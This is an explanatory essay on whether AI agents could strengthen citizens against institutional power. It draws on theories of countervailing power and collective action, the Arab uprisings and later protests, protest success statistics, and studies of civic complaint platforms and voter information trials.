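# Designing AI agents that strengthen citizens against concentrated institutional power

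## Background: institutional power, accountability and AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out tasks with limited human input, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Several researchers have proposed that agents could help the weaker side in disputes with an institution, meaning a government body or a large company whose decisions bind or strongly affect people. An agent might file a claim for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, or go through years of public contracts for a local newspaper. These researchers hope that people with such help would become a counterweight, able to make an institution change a decision, explain it or face consequences for it. But institutions can run agents too, and can usually afford more of them, so giving everyone cheap expertise does not by itself determine who benefits.

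### Why institutions usually win

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a city housing office refuses a tenant rent support, saying she sent no proof of income. She did send it, but the office filed it under the wrong name. The office holds the records, has a legal department and staff who know the rules, has dealt with thousands of similar complaints, and loses nothing by waiting. The tenant has never appealed a decision, has rent due on the first of the month, and has no way of knowing that forty other tenants, each dealing with the office alone, got the same letter for the same reason.

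The American legal scholar Marc Galanter developed a theory of this kind of imbalance in 1974. As Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer recount in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, he divided the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters" and "repeat players", and explained the results of trials by the structure of the legal system. A repeat player can plan beyond the current case, settling the disputes it would lose and fighting the ones likely to produce a rule that helps it next time. A one-shotter, such as the tenant who wants her rent paid, has little reason to care what rule her case sets.

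Researchers still disagree about how well Galanter's theory holds. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead Over Time*, a study of US federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988, cites earlier research that supports it in a wide variety of appeal courts. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert thought it still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead in litigation, and he saw no proof that repeated play matters there. Court records are a poor guide to the tenant's problem because win rates leave out people who give up after the first letter. If practice does matter, an agent that draws on thousands of earlier appeals can give a first-time claimant some of the office's experience, but not its ability to wait or its stake in the next case.

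### Countervailing power and collective action

The best-known name for a counterweight of this kind is "countervailing power", from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952). Galbraith argued that economists had looked for restraints on big firms only among those firms' competitors, and had missed the restraint that came from customers and suppliers. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), which attacks the idea, quotes him as calling the process "self-generating", because a strong seller's monopoly profit gives its buyers a reason to grow strong enough to take a share. According to *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008), his examples included a national grocery chain that bargains down food producers and carmakers that bargain down steel producers. Economists have argued over the idea ever since. Snyder reports that nobody has established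 whether large buyers pass their discounts on to consumers, and that in some models consumer prices rise. Two studies, of pharmaceuticals and of hospital services, found discounts for large buyers only where suppliers competed. That is discouraging for the tenant, who has no other housing office to go to. Customers of a monopoly cannot credibly threaten to leave, so the pressure has to come from a court, a regulator or an election.

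Mancur Olson, another economist, doubted that counterweights form by themselves. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, lists Galbraith's theory among those that took it for granted that people with a common interest will act on it, which they often do not. If farmers win a tariff, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign. Suppose a contribution costs one person c and brings a total benefit b to a group of n identical members. The contributor's own share is b/n, so self-interest favours contributing only if b/n is greater than c. That share shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth of the benefit with ten members to a millionth with a million. The result is the collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed than if none did, yet each has a reason to leave it to the others. Olson thought a group could overcome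 this problem if it was small, like two firms that dominate an industry, or if it had "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person contributed, such as a union's power to make membership a condition of employment. The unemployed have neither advantage, and Olson observed that they are nowhere organised. He concluded that collective action tends to favour those who are already well placed.

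Olson's problem doesn't apply to the tenant's own appeal, since the rent support goes to her alone, but it does apply to getting the office to stop misfiling documents, because all the tenants benefit whoever complains. Agents could help by lowering c. If joining a complaint takes two minutes of checking an agent's draft instead of an evening, it can become worthwhile for each tenant even in fairly large groups. Agents could also help with a simpler obstacle, lack of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes collective action problems from coordination problems, in which people's interests agree and they only lack information. Forty-one tenants who have never heard of one another face both kinds of problem.

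Membership organisations are the traditional remedy for concentrated power, and legal scholars describe them using Galbraith's term "countervailing power". In *Constructing Countervailing Power*, Andrias and Sachs apply the term to American politics, citing the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that policy bears no relation to what the poor want when the well-off want something different. Researchers have found an exception where citizens belong to large, politically active associations, which pool their members' money, tell officials what the members want, and understand government well enough to monitor it. These associations have declined in the United States over recent decades, and Andrias and Sachs want the law to help tenants, debtors and welfare recipients build new ones. An AI agent could take on much of the monitoring and paperwork, but it cannot supply members who vote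 or go on strike.

### The accountability chain

Holding an institution to account takes four steps, which make up the accountability chain. Someone has to find out that a decision was wrong (information) and then do something about it, such as lodge an appeal (action). The institution has to correct the decision or justify it (response). If it does neither, it has to face a consequence, such as a court order or a fine (penalty).

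In a hypothetical year, the housing office wrongly refuses rent support to 1,000 tenants. Of these, 300 realise that the refusal is a mistake, and 100 appeal. The office has enough reviewers to decide 80 appeals, and it grants them all. The next year, a charity releases a free tool that explains refusal letters, and 900 tenants spot the mistake. If a third of them appeal, as before, the office receives 300 appeals but still decides only 80. Three times as many tenants recognise the mistake and appeal, but the same number get their rent support, and the queue grows from 20 to 220.

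Suppose instead that the law requires the office to pay automatically whenever it leaves an appeal unanswered for eight weeks. The queue now costs the office money, so its managers have a reason to hire reviewers or stop losing documents. The same tool then helps some 300 tenants, where 100 would otherwise have appealed. Conversely, a tribunal that can fine the office does little good if hardly any tenants reach it.

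### What an AI agent can do

A language model on its own could not take the tenant through those steps. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, explain that a bare model has no memory, cannot start anything, and can only produce output in reply to a prompt. It becomes part of an agent when developers surround it with other software. Some of this software brings in information, including instructions from the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Some turns the model's output into actions by running code or operating other programs. The rest supports planning, memory and the checking of results. The model controls this software and revises the plan as each step produces new information.

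A chatbot could tell the tenant what the refusal letter means. An agent could look up the housing rules, find the old email with her payslips attached, draft the appeal, submit it through the office's website, and send a reminder if no answer came within eight weeks.

Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish task-autonomy, the ability to complete a given task unsupervised, from role-autonomy, the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing what to work on. Their analysis assumes agents with considerable task-autonomy but little role-autonomy, which match competent or expert humans at a wide range of tasks but still need someone to start them. This was a conjecture in September 2025, and they warned that a gap between agents' capability and reliability might delay serious uses for years. The conjecture has held up well in software, where by late 2026 agents, alone or in large teams, often finish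 programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programming is a favourable case, though, because failed tests reveal mistakes immediately. A mistake in a tenant's appeal may come to light months later, when the office rejects it, and by then the tenant may have missed the deadline for another.

### Citizens, watchdogs and legislatures

The people who might use such agents lack different things. A citizen with a claim knows what she wants from the institution and often has a legal right to an answer, but she lacks expertise and time. A watchdog, such as a journalist, an auditor or a campaign group, looks for wrongdoing that nobody has yet noticed, usually across many cases. It needs access to records and enough people to read them, and its findings have no force until a court, a regulator or the voters act on them. In the housing case, a newspaper would be the one to discover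 that forty-one tenants had received the same letter.

A legislature that oversees an executive can change the law or withhold money, but it is usually short of staff. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that legislators, especially in local and state government, have therefore long turned to lobbyists and interest groups for help drafting bills. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, they say they think AI tools are increasingly just as easy to use. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, a city councillor used ChatGPT to help write a bill on water infrastructure, which in 2023 became the first known law written by AI. In their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders expect AI to help lawmakers write more complex legislation and so defer less to the executive.

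### Disagreement over who gains

Lazar and Cuéllar hope for agents that work as shields and as advocates. A shield would protect its user from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks, for instance by obscuring her online traces. An advocate would assert her rights when an institution used its power against her unjustly, or represent a community in decisions it lacks the people to follow. They think neither will come about by default. On the present course, they expect most people to use the digital world through agents owned by the big platforms, which will monitor and govern their users much as platforms do now. This prospect explains the interest in what Lazar, Sayash Kapoor and Noam Kolt call agent advocates, which answer only to the user. Lazar and Cuéllar decline to forecast the net effect of agents on society, and they put repairing courts, parliaments and civic associations ahead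 of any technical fix. They also would not let agents make collective decisions, because people on the losing side need to see how a decision was made if they are to accept it.

Schneier and Sanders see AI as an amplifier of power. According to *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an article about their book, they think its effect on democracy depends less on the technology than on how people choose to apply it. In *Rewiring Democracy*, an interview with Jacobsen, Sanders said that both powerful and powerless people can benefit from AI, but the powerful have many advantages in getting the most out of it. Some of his colleagues in Massachusetts use it to help groups agree on policy proposals. The ruler of Dubai has promised to use it for a legislative plan covering both local and federal law, which no ordinary ChatGPT user could do however good the model became.

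If AI agents double the power of a party with ten units and a party with one, the ratio stays at ten to one while the gap grows from nine units to eighteen. Citizens become stronger relative to institutions only if agents help them more than they help institutions. This is plausible in some cases. A tenant who could not have appealed at all and now files a competent appeal has gained a great deal, while an office that already employs ten lawyers gets little from an eleventh. Lazar and Cuéllar rely on something similar when they answer the objection that whoever can pay for more computing power will get better results. They reply that citizens do not need the best agents, only "widely available, sufficiently powerful tools". That seems right for a dispute that depends on a missing payslip, but less so where each side's agent has to out-argue the other's.

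Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the image of the amplifier altogether and argue that some advanced AI systems already function as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises, because these systems make consequential decisions and shape what people can choose. Their claim is about function and does not attribute personhood to AI. If they are right, a citizen who uses an agent to challenge an institution needs to watch the agent's power as well as the institution's.

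Sceptics, including the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, expect institutions to gain more from AI agents than citizens do. Similar doubts about computing predate language models. Lazar and Cuéllar recall that in 1984 the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote of "computer romantics" who believed that each new advance would finally fulfil computing's promise to democracy. Winner himself thought that more powerful technologies serve the powerful first, best and perhaps only. Lazar and Cuéllar judge that the romantics were closer to the truth for computing's first half-century, when computers and democracy spread together. Since then, the share of humanity living in democracies has fallen from about half in 2016 to just over a quarter in 2024. This decline is weak evidence about the effects of computers, but Schneier blames technology for part of the concentration of power. He told Jacobsen that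 this had already happened with social media, when the powerful gained more power and then used it to obtain laws that protected it.

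## What the Arab uprisings showed about cheap mobilisation

Many people expected the internet to be a counterweight to institutional power before anyone proposed AI agents for that role, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 were their best evidence. Social media made it much easier to spread news of an abuse and to gather a crowd, which are the first two steps of the accountability chain. The presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell within weeks. Most of the argument since then has been about the later steps, where the institution has to respond or face a penalty.

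### The hopes of 2010 and 2011

Diamond (2010), a political scientist at Stanford, named this hope in *Liberation Technology*. His definition, quoted in iRevolutions' *Is Ushahidi a Liberation Technology?* (2010), covers any information and communication technology that "can expand political, social, and economic freedom". But he also warned that autocrats were learning to use the same tools, and that the outcome would also depend on political organisation and strategy.

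Wael Ghonim helped create the Facebook page behind Egypt's first protests. Minutes after President Hosni Mubarak gave up power in February 2011, he told a reporter, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet," according to The Nation's *Revolution 2.0*. But he accepted that the revolt had older roots and that people in the streets had driven it.

The writer Evgeny Morozov had already accused Western observers of "irrational exuberance" about Iran's 2009 protests, in an extract from his book *The Net Delusion* reprinted as Open Rights Group's *The Dark Side of Internet Freedom* (2011). He thought young Iranians on Twitter fitted a story that these observers already believed. The Internet Governance Project quotes him on two errors: "cyber-utopianism", roughly the belief that online communication favours the oppressed, and "Internet centrism", the habit of approaching political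 problems through the internet rather than through the country concerned.

### Tunisia and Egypt

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian fruit vendor whom local officials had repeatedly harassed, set himself on fire. Protests spread across the country, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled after nearly 23 years in power. Tunisia had some of the strictest internet controls in the world, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Its bloggers had years of practice evading them, so they were sending news abroad before the international media began covering the protests.

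Egyptians took to the streets on 25 January 2011, eleven days after Ben Ali fled. The Facebook page We Are All Khaled Said, named after a young man whom police had beaten to death, had invited people to protest that day, and hundreds of thousands clicked yes. Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), which draws on a survey of more than a thousand Tahrir Square protesters, puts the day's turnout at a few thousand, compared with about 150 at a protest on the same date a year earlier. Facebook had suspended the page two months before the protests because its administrators used pseudonyms, and restored it only after advocates intervened, according to EFF.

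By 26 January the Egyptian government had blocked Twitter and Facebook. At 12:34 a.m. on 28 January five internet providers shut down their networks. According to EFF, Egypt had no central switch, but a few orders were enough because there were only a handful of providers and all of them needed a government licence. The Los Angeles Times reported that one provider said the law obliged it to comply. Noor, which hosted the stock exchange, stayed online and left about 7% of the country connected. The blackout lasted five days by EFF's count.

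The Egyptian government's shutdown of internet and mobile phone service backfired. People in Cairo already knew where the protest was, so the shutdown did little to hide it, and relatives who could no longer phone the protesters went to the square to find them. Protesters collected video clips in a media tent and carried the most striking ones across a bridge to the home of someone who used Noor, an internet provider that was still online. Foreign journalists who had been following individual Egyptians on Twitter lost contact with them and wrote about that. Mubarak resigned after eighteen days of protest.

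The people who had started the uprising fared much worse afterwards. Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood won the election but never gained control of the old state apparatus. In July 2013, the army seized power, citing a large rally against the Brotherhood as its justification, and then killed more than six hundred people in Cairo's Rabaa Square. It is also uncertain whether the internet deserves credit for the initial uprising. EFF cites later research which found that digital tools helped people share information and coordinate, but were "neither the spark nor the engine of revolt".

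### Growth without the means to decide

Tufekci offers the fullest explanation of why movements that gather so quickly often achieve so little afterwards. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent six months preparing for one day. They planned the transport on paper forms and index cards, argued over how radical one speaker could be, and kept mayonnaise out of the packed lunches in case it spoiled in the August heat. By the end they had also built a network of people who trusted one another, could delegate, and had practice in settling disputes. Tufekci calls these by-products "network internalities". Digital tools remove the work that produces them, so a movement that gathers through a hashtag gets the crowd without developing them.

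A protest movement's lack of agreed representatives shows when the situation changes. In 2013 a small occupation to save Gezi Park in Istanbul grew within days into the largest spontaneous protest in Turkey's history. In a survey by the polling firm KONDA, 69% of the protesters in the park said they had first heard of it through social media, and only about 21% had ties to a party or a non-governmental organisation. When the government offered talks, nobody could say who represented the protesters. Officials first invited a group that included television actors, and the protesters derided it. Officials then picked a more plausible set of activists themselves. These negotiators returned with an offer to hold a national vote on the park's future, which some protesters cheered and others booed.

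The protesters then broke into groups of several hundred and talked for about nine hours. They had no way to make a binding decision, so some took down their tents and others stayed. The prime minister declared that the government had made its offer and everyone should leave the park. A few hours later the police cleared it. Tufekci calls this inability to change course "tactical freeze" and contrasts it with the American civil rights movement, which between 1955 and 1964 moved from a bus boycott to sit-ins and then to freedom rides.

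A movement with leaders might not have won more at Gezi, since some officials had opposed any concession and the park did survive, at least for a time. Technology was also not the only reason the protesters lacked leaders. Many of them distrusted representatives on principle and would not have elected any. Still, Tufekci later heard from the government side that having no one to negotiate with had frustrated officials but had also let them shape events as they liked. The ruling party won two major elections in less than a year.

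### Why a cheap march tells officials less

According to Tufekci, governments treat a protest as a signal of what else its organisers could do, such as unseat politicians or stop a city from working. They rarely yield because of the crowd's physical force. She borrows the idea of a signal from biology, where a gazelle that jumps high in front of a lion shows that it can probably outrun the lion. The display is convincing because a weak gazelle cannot manage it. If a device let any gazelle jump that high, lions would stop paying attention. In February 2003 people marched in nearly 600 cities against the coming invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush compared the protesters to a focus group, and invaded a month later.

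Some invented numbers make the logic exact. Suppose that 20 movements in every 100 are strong, in the sense that they could swing an election, and that 90% of strong movements stage a big march. Let w be the share of weak movements that manage one too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a movement is strong, given that it has staged a big march, is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × w).

When a march takes months of work, w might be 10%. Then 18 strong movements and 8 weak ones march, and an official who sees a march should think it 69% likely that the movement behind it is strong. When a march takes only a few days of posting, w might rise to 60%. Then 48 weak movements march along with the same 18 strong ones, and the probability drops to 27%, only a little above the 20% the official would assume without a march.

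Strong movements are as strong as before, but they have lost a way of proving it and need to find another that few weak movements can copy. Suppose a fifth of movements are strong, and half of the strong ones but only 2% of the weak ones could keep up a general strike. A movement that kept one up would then have an 86% chance of being strong.

How much an act of protest demands of someone depends on the danger as well as the effort. Tufekci points out that the Chinese dissident Ai Weiwei risked more by tweeting than she did by joining many antiwar marches in the United States. Officials also have to notice that mobilising has become easier or safer before they discount it. In January 2011, just after the revolution in Tunisia, Egypt's rulers saw hundreds of thousands of clicks on a Facebook invitation and took the threat seriously. A government that has since watched several such invitations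 come to nothing might not take the next one seriously.

The same reasoning applies to letters to officials once AI can write them in bulk. It matters less for a tenant appealing against a housing office if the office is legally required to decide her appeal, however little political power she has.

Attention helps a movement even where it does not signal strength. Tufekci distinguishes a movement's capacity to get its story heard from its capacity to disrupt and its capacity to win elections or change institutions. She thinks digital tools mainly help with the first. Her best example is Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police killings of black people. In the year after the killing of the teenager Trayvon Martin in 2012, the share of young people who told pollsters that the police were unfair to black people rose from 42% to 63%. Tahrir's young liberals could tell their story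 to the world and block central Cairo, but they had no organisation for contesting an election.

### How governments adapted

Governments also learned to shut down the internet. EFF counts 304 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, which was a record until 2025. Better monitoring may explain part of the rise, since a coalition of advocacy groups has been documenting shutdowns since 2016, but some governments have clearly changed their laws too. Kazakhstan let more agencies cut the internet without a court decision. India issued rules in 2017 on how officials may suspend telecom services, and an Indian tracker has recorded more than 900 shutdowns there, almost half of them in Jammu and Kashmir.

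A shutdown hurts business and annoys people who were not protesting, so many governments prefer to target individuals. After 2011, states across the Middle East and North Africa bought systems for monitoring activists' pages and tracking people in real time, according to EFF. Some also bought spyware such as NSO Group's Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. *Virtual Freedom*, by the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, describes a unit of Egypt's public prosecution that watches social media for offences as they happen. *Digital Authoritarianism in Egypt* (2019) documents 333 cases between 2011 and mid-2019 in which the authorities acted against bloggers, online journalists and social media users, with a steep rise in arrests. Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law allows up to six months in prison for visiting a banned website.

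Governments also put pressure on platforms. EFF reports that governments have required companies to store data locally or appoint a legal representative in the country, which gives officials someone to threaten with fines when a post stays up. Many companies complied with more removal requests after 2011.

Tufekci describes a subtler method, in which a government leaves a true report online but buries it under distractions, hoaxes and attacks on whoever published it, until readers no longer know what to believe and give up. A government can also leave a protest alone, since using tear gas would attract attention. Waiting makes sense if the march took little effort to organise and its organisers have no plan for the following week.

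### Falling success rates

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) provides the broadest figures on whether protest still works. They cover only "maximalist" campaigns, which try to remove a national leader or win territorial independence, so a campaign for a new housing law is not counted. A campaign succeeds if it achieves its aim within a year of its peak. Egypt's 2011 uprising therefore counts as a success, even though the army overthrew the elected government two years later.

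About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. The nonviolent success rate stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34%. Only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded in that period, so protesters would not have gained by taking up arms.

Chenoweth doubts that tougher regimes are the main reason, because people tend to call a regime unshakeable until the day it falls. Governments have probably become better at dividing movements from within, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements:

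- Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.
- Campaigns rely too much on demonstrations, and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation that cost elites money.
- Digital organising brings people out quickly but leaves them less able to plan and negotiate, and easier to watch.
- More than half of nonviolent movements in 2010–19 had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gives governments an excuse for repression.

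These explanations agree with Tufekci's, but they rest on trends that moved together, and the same numbers have another possible explanation. The 2010s saw 96 new nonviolent campaigns, against 60 in the decade before. If organising became easier, more campaigns with poor prospects would have started, and the average success rate would have dropped even if strong campaigns did no worse. A one-third success rate among 96 campaigns gives 32 successes, which would have been a rate of 53% among 60 campaigns. Easier mobilisation could therefore lower the success rate without reducing the number of governments that fall.

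### Does access to the internet cause protest?

Two economics studies come closer to isolating the technology's effect. Both address the problem that places with good connections also tend to be richer and more urban.

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) matched maps of mobile phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of protests. To separate the effect of phones from the effect of wealth, they used differences in how often lightning strikes, because frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of coverage for reasons that have little to do with politics. They found that coverage increased protest during economic downturns, when people had a grievance to share. It made people respond more to bad economic news and to their neighbours' decisions to protest.

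*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies how the social network VK affected the Russian protests of 2011. The founder's fellow students were among VK's first users, so the network caught on earlier in their home towns. The researchers compared these towns with the home towns of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in the number of VK users in a town raised the number of protesters by 19%. This seems to have been due to better coordination rather than the spread of criticism of the government online, since VK increased support for the government.

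Morozov was therefore too sceptical if he meant that the internet hardly matters to protest. The network made it easier to take part, and more people did, which fits Olson's argument. But both studies measure turnout, and neither shows that a government changed anything as a result. Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency a few months after the Russian protests.

### Protests and AI tools since 2024

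Young protesters in several countries have since been more successful. In June 2024 Kenyans organised online against a finance bill that would have raised taxes, and a developer released a chatbot, Finance Bill GPT, that explained the long bill's clauses. After protesters broke into parliament and police shot some of them dead, President William Ruto refused to sign the bill. The crowds that made him give way would probably have formed without the chatbot. In July the government of Bangladesh cut off the internet during student protests over job quotas, but the protests grew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country on 5 August.

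Nepal's protests are harder for Tufekci's theory to explain. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, police killed 19 people on the first day of the protests that followed, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of protesters then debated on Discord, a chat platform, and voted there for a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as interim leader. She took office within the week. A leaderless movement had made a collective choice in days, which the Gezi movement could not do. But the online vote had no legal force, and Karki's appointment resulted from talks with the president and the army chief.

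*How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports on a Harvard workshop in December 2024 where a participant described how Russian activists had used AI to scan millions of hours of polling-station video from the 2018 election. The software counted the people who entered and voted, and flagged movements near the ballot boxes that suggested ballot stuffing. The Russian government, which owned the cameras, then stopped releasing election footage, so the activists could no longer do this analysis.

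*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarises a second workshop, held in December 2025. It mentions a chatbot "candidate" in Belarus, which opposition activists created to protest against limits on who could stand, and AI newsreaders that reported on repression in Venezuela in 2024, when doing so was dangerous for human newsreaders. Participants agreed that movements should not ignore AI while their opponents used it. They wanted people to keep control of strategy and AI to do work such as cleaning data and summarising what canvassers hear. Some participants who had tried chatbots for outreach found that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine.

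The workshops gathered the views of invited activists, technologists and scholars, and did not measure whether AI helps a movement win. The 2025 group planned a late-2026 evaluation of the most promising tools. Its participants also worried that a movement that hands its dull jobs to AI may end up with fewer people who can lead it, because newcomers learn to organise by doing those jobs. This concern is very close to Tufekci's network internalities. The 2024 workshop, however, suggested using AI to provide what Gezi lacked, through chatbots that mediate disputes and digital assemblies that help activists agree on goals. An agent that summarised nine hours of discussion in the park could have shown the protesters where they agreed, but they would still have needed a rule, accepted beforehand, for turning that agreement into a decision.

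## Why most civic platforms did not make governments respond

Most people who complain to a public body want something smaller than a change in government policy, such as a working water pump or a teacher who turns up for lessons. Since the late 2000s, charities, aid donors and governments have built websites and text-message services to collect such complaints. These services are a form of civic tech (software that helps people monitor, petition or take part in government) and the nearest precedent for an AI agent that files complaints. Researchers have tracked many of the complaints, and their research shows where the complaints stopped.

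### From report to repair

Lungisa, a website in Cape Town, had a typical design. A resident who found a blocked drain filled in an online form, the site sent the report to the responsible city department, and Lungisa's staff investigated further. Other residents could see the report and check whether it was still open. But a website can't send out a repair crew or punish a department that ignores reports, so the department still had to clear the drain, and someone else had to be able to punish it if it didn't.

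Other platforms had problems at different stages, from collecting reports to resolving them. Maji Matone, a Tanzanian service for reporting broken rural water supplies by text message, received only 53 messages in its first six months against a target of 3,000, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* (2016). Its operators then abandoned it. In the Indian state of Karnataka, online complaint systems sorted problems into fixed categories that left out some priorities of poor urban women. Huduma, a Kenyan platform, collected 3,000 reports by text, email and Twitter, but an assessment found that officials had resolved none of them.

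### How 23 platforms performed

The last two examples come from the broadest comparison of such platforms. Peixoto and Fox (2016) reviewed 23 of them in 17 countries, nearly all in the global South, in *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (ICT is information and communications technology). They distinguished uptake, the number of people who use a platform, from responsiveness, which they defined as clearly identifiable action by a government or service provider after citizens had spoken up. Where they could, they measured responsiveness as the share of reports that led to action. Elsewhere they judged before-and-after changes against the project's goals.

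| Responsiveness | Share of reports acted on | Platforms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% or more | 7 | Lungisa, South Africa (98%); I Change My City, India (51%) |
| Medium | 20–50% | 4 | Maji Matone, Tanzania (40%); Pressure Pan, Brazil (24% of campaigns) |
| Low | under 20% | 12 | Check My School, Philippines (11%); LAPOR, Indonesia (8%); Chemi Kucha, Georgia (4%) |

One sentence in the paper mentions eight highly responsive platforms, but the case-by-case table lists seven. Even seven may be too many, because two of them only just reached the threshold and Lungisa's 98% comes from its own website, where Lungisa itself decided which complaints counted as solved. Rio de Janeiro's 1746 service reported solving 99% of complaints, but only 74% of its users were satisfied. On the other hand, several of the twelve low ratings mean only that researchers found no documented response.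 As Peixoto and Fox point out, the sample is also not representative, so the proportions can't be generalized to civic tech as a whole.

Eight platforms had high uptake, meaning more than 100,000 votes, reports or other contributions, but only three of them were also highly responsive. Four of the 15 platforms with lower uptake were highly responsive. With so few cases, the difference in proportions is not meaningful.

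One popular platform that failed is U-Report, which the UN children's agency UNICEF runs to poll young Ugandans by text message and pass the results to members of parliament. It had more than 299,000 registered users, and UNICEF called it a "killer app", but a detailed evaluation found no systematic evidence that it had affected policy or what members of parliament did. Its users were also not typical of the people who most depend on public services, since 47% had some university education and a quarter worked for the government.

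Some practitioners treat continued use as a sign that a government is responding, because people would otherwise give up. Peixoto and Fox partly accept this but cite U-Report as a cautionary example. AI agents would make continued use an even less reliable sign, because people may keep filing complaints that nobody answers if an agent can file each one in seconds.

### Capacity and willingness

Peixoto and Fox explain the results by separating an institution's capacity to respond from its willingness. A water company may want to repair leaks but not know where they are, or which crew ignored the last report. A platform can help a lot with that. If the managers don't care about leaks, a more accurate map won't make much difference. Peixoto and Fox conclude that most platforms have improved capacity but have yet to influence willingness. The World Bank similarly wrote that for harder problems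 technology "helps only when governments are already responsive".

MajiVoice, a complaint system for water companies in Kenyan cities, is the best example of a platform that added capacity where companies already had a reason to respond. Staff attach each complaint to a work order, so managers can see whether anyone has dealt with it. Response times halved after the system was introduced, and in a survey of 1,064 customers 60% were satisfied. Customers made three-quarters of their complaints in person and 21% by phone. Fewer than 3% arrived by text message or online, although people often describe MajiVoice as a digital platform. The handling of complaints after they arrived was what mattered. Peixoto and Fox attribute the differences in responsiveness to contracts that the government renews only if a provider performs well, and to an oversight body that monitors the response. The water regulator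 can also start legal action against companies that miss its standards.

The government of Punjab, in Pakistan, texted and phoned people who had just used a public service to ask whether they were satisfied and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. It made more than six million calls and got answers from about 15% of the people it tried to reach, by far the highest uptake of the 23 platforms. Officials took about 6,000 administrative actions as a result, mostly warnings, with some apologies and a few suspensions and dismissals. Peixoto and Fox rated the government's responsiveness as medium.

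Punjab's senior officials seem to have wanted to act, but civil service rules limited how far they could punish staff. They also depended on those staff for the phone numbers, and some local officials entered fake or incorrect ones so that the system could not reach the people they had served. An institution's leaders may therefore be willing to act and still fail if the people being checked control the information. A tenant's agent could face the same problem with the housing office from the earlier example if the office keeps the only record of what she submitted.

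### Private feedback and public pressure

Punjab did not publish what people told it. Peixoto and Fox call this user feedback: individuals report to managers, who decide what to do. In civic action, by contrast, people make a demand publicly and together, so ignoring it hurts officials politically. Fourteen of the 23 platforms were in between, collecting individual reports but publishing them. Montevideo's Por Mi Barrio, for instance, puts each broken streetlight on a public map and shows whether the city has repaired it. People who see the same unrepaired fault could then organise, although the website does not do that for them.

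Publishing feedback does not seem to have been enough. Peixoto and Fox suggest that publicity and collective action may both be necessary, noting that five of the seven highly responsive platforms published their feedback. But so did 18 of all 23, a slightly higher proportion. Offline action, such as staff chasing officials or citizens monitoring promised work, looks more promising. Six of the seven highly responsive platforms had it, compared with 14 of the 23 overall. In Brazil, campaigns on the petition site Pressure Pan were three times as likely to succeed when its staff helped to mobilise people.

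A government also ran, or was a partner in, all seven of the highly responsive platforms. Partnership may make officials respond, or officials who already intended to respond may have been more willing to become partners. Probably both are true. Partnership does not guarantee responses, since the Indian site I Paid a Bribe had a formal arrangement with the authorities and got very few. There is also a risk that an office that helps run a tool could come to control it.

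Legal obligation is a firmer basis for government response than goodwill. In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, residents vote online and in person on public investments, and state law requires the government to put the winning projects in its budget. It included all of them, but Peixoto and Fox did not check how much of the money the state then spent, so it is uncertain whether the projects were carried out.

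### Trials of information and accountability

Platforms that publish official failings also assume that people who learn about a failing will act on it. Researchers have tested this assumption in elections, where voters can easily punish politicians. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a coordinated set of trials known as Metaketa I. The researchers planned seven trials in six countries, agreed on the analysis in advance, and completed six trials across Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Within two months of an election, randomly chosen voters privately received a flyer, text message or video about how their politicians had performed. In Benin, the information covered the work of national assembly members, and in Brazil, it covered whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts.

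The researchers then compared the votes of people who had received the information with those of similar people who had not, using 24,007 observations. News that was better than a voter expected raised support for the incumbent by 0.62 percentage points. News that was worse than expected also raised support, by 0.36 points, when it should have reduced it. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and overall turnout did not change. The trials could reliably detect only shifts of about five percentage points or more, so they may have missed a smaller effect that could still decide a close race.

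Voters' earlier opinions had almost no correlation with the politicians' actual records, so prior knowledge does not explain why they ignored the information. On average, the messages did not change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort, which suggests that voters received the facts but did not believe that those facts mattered.

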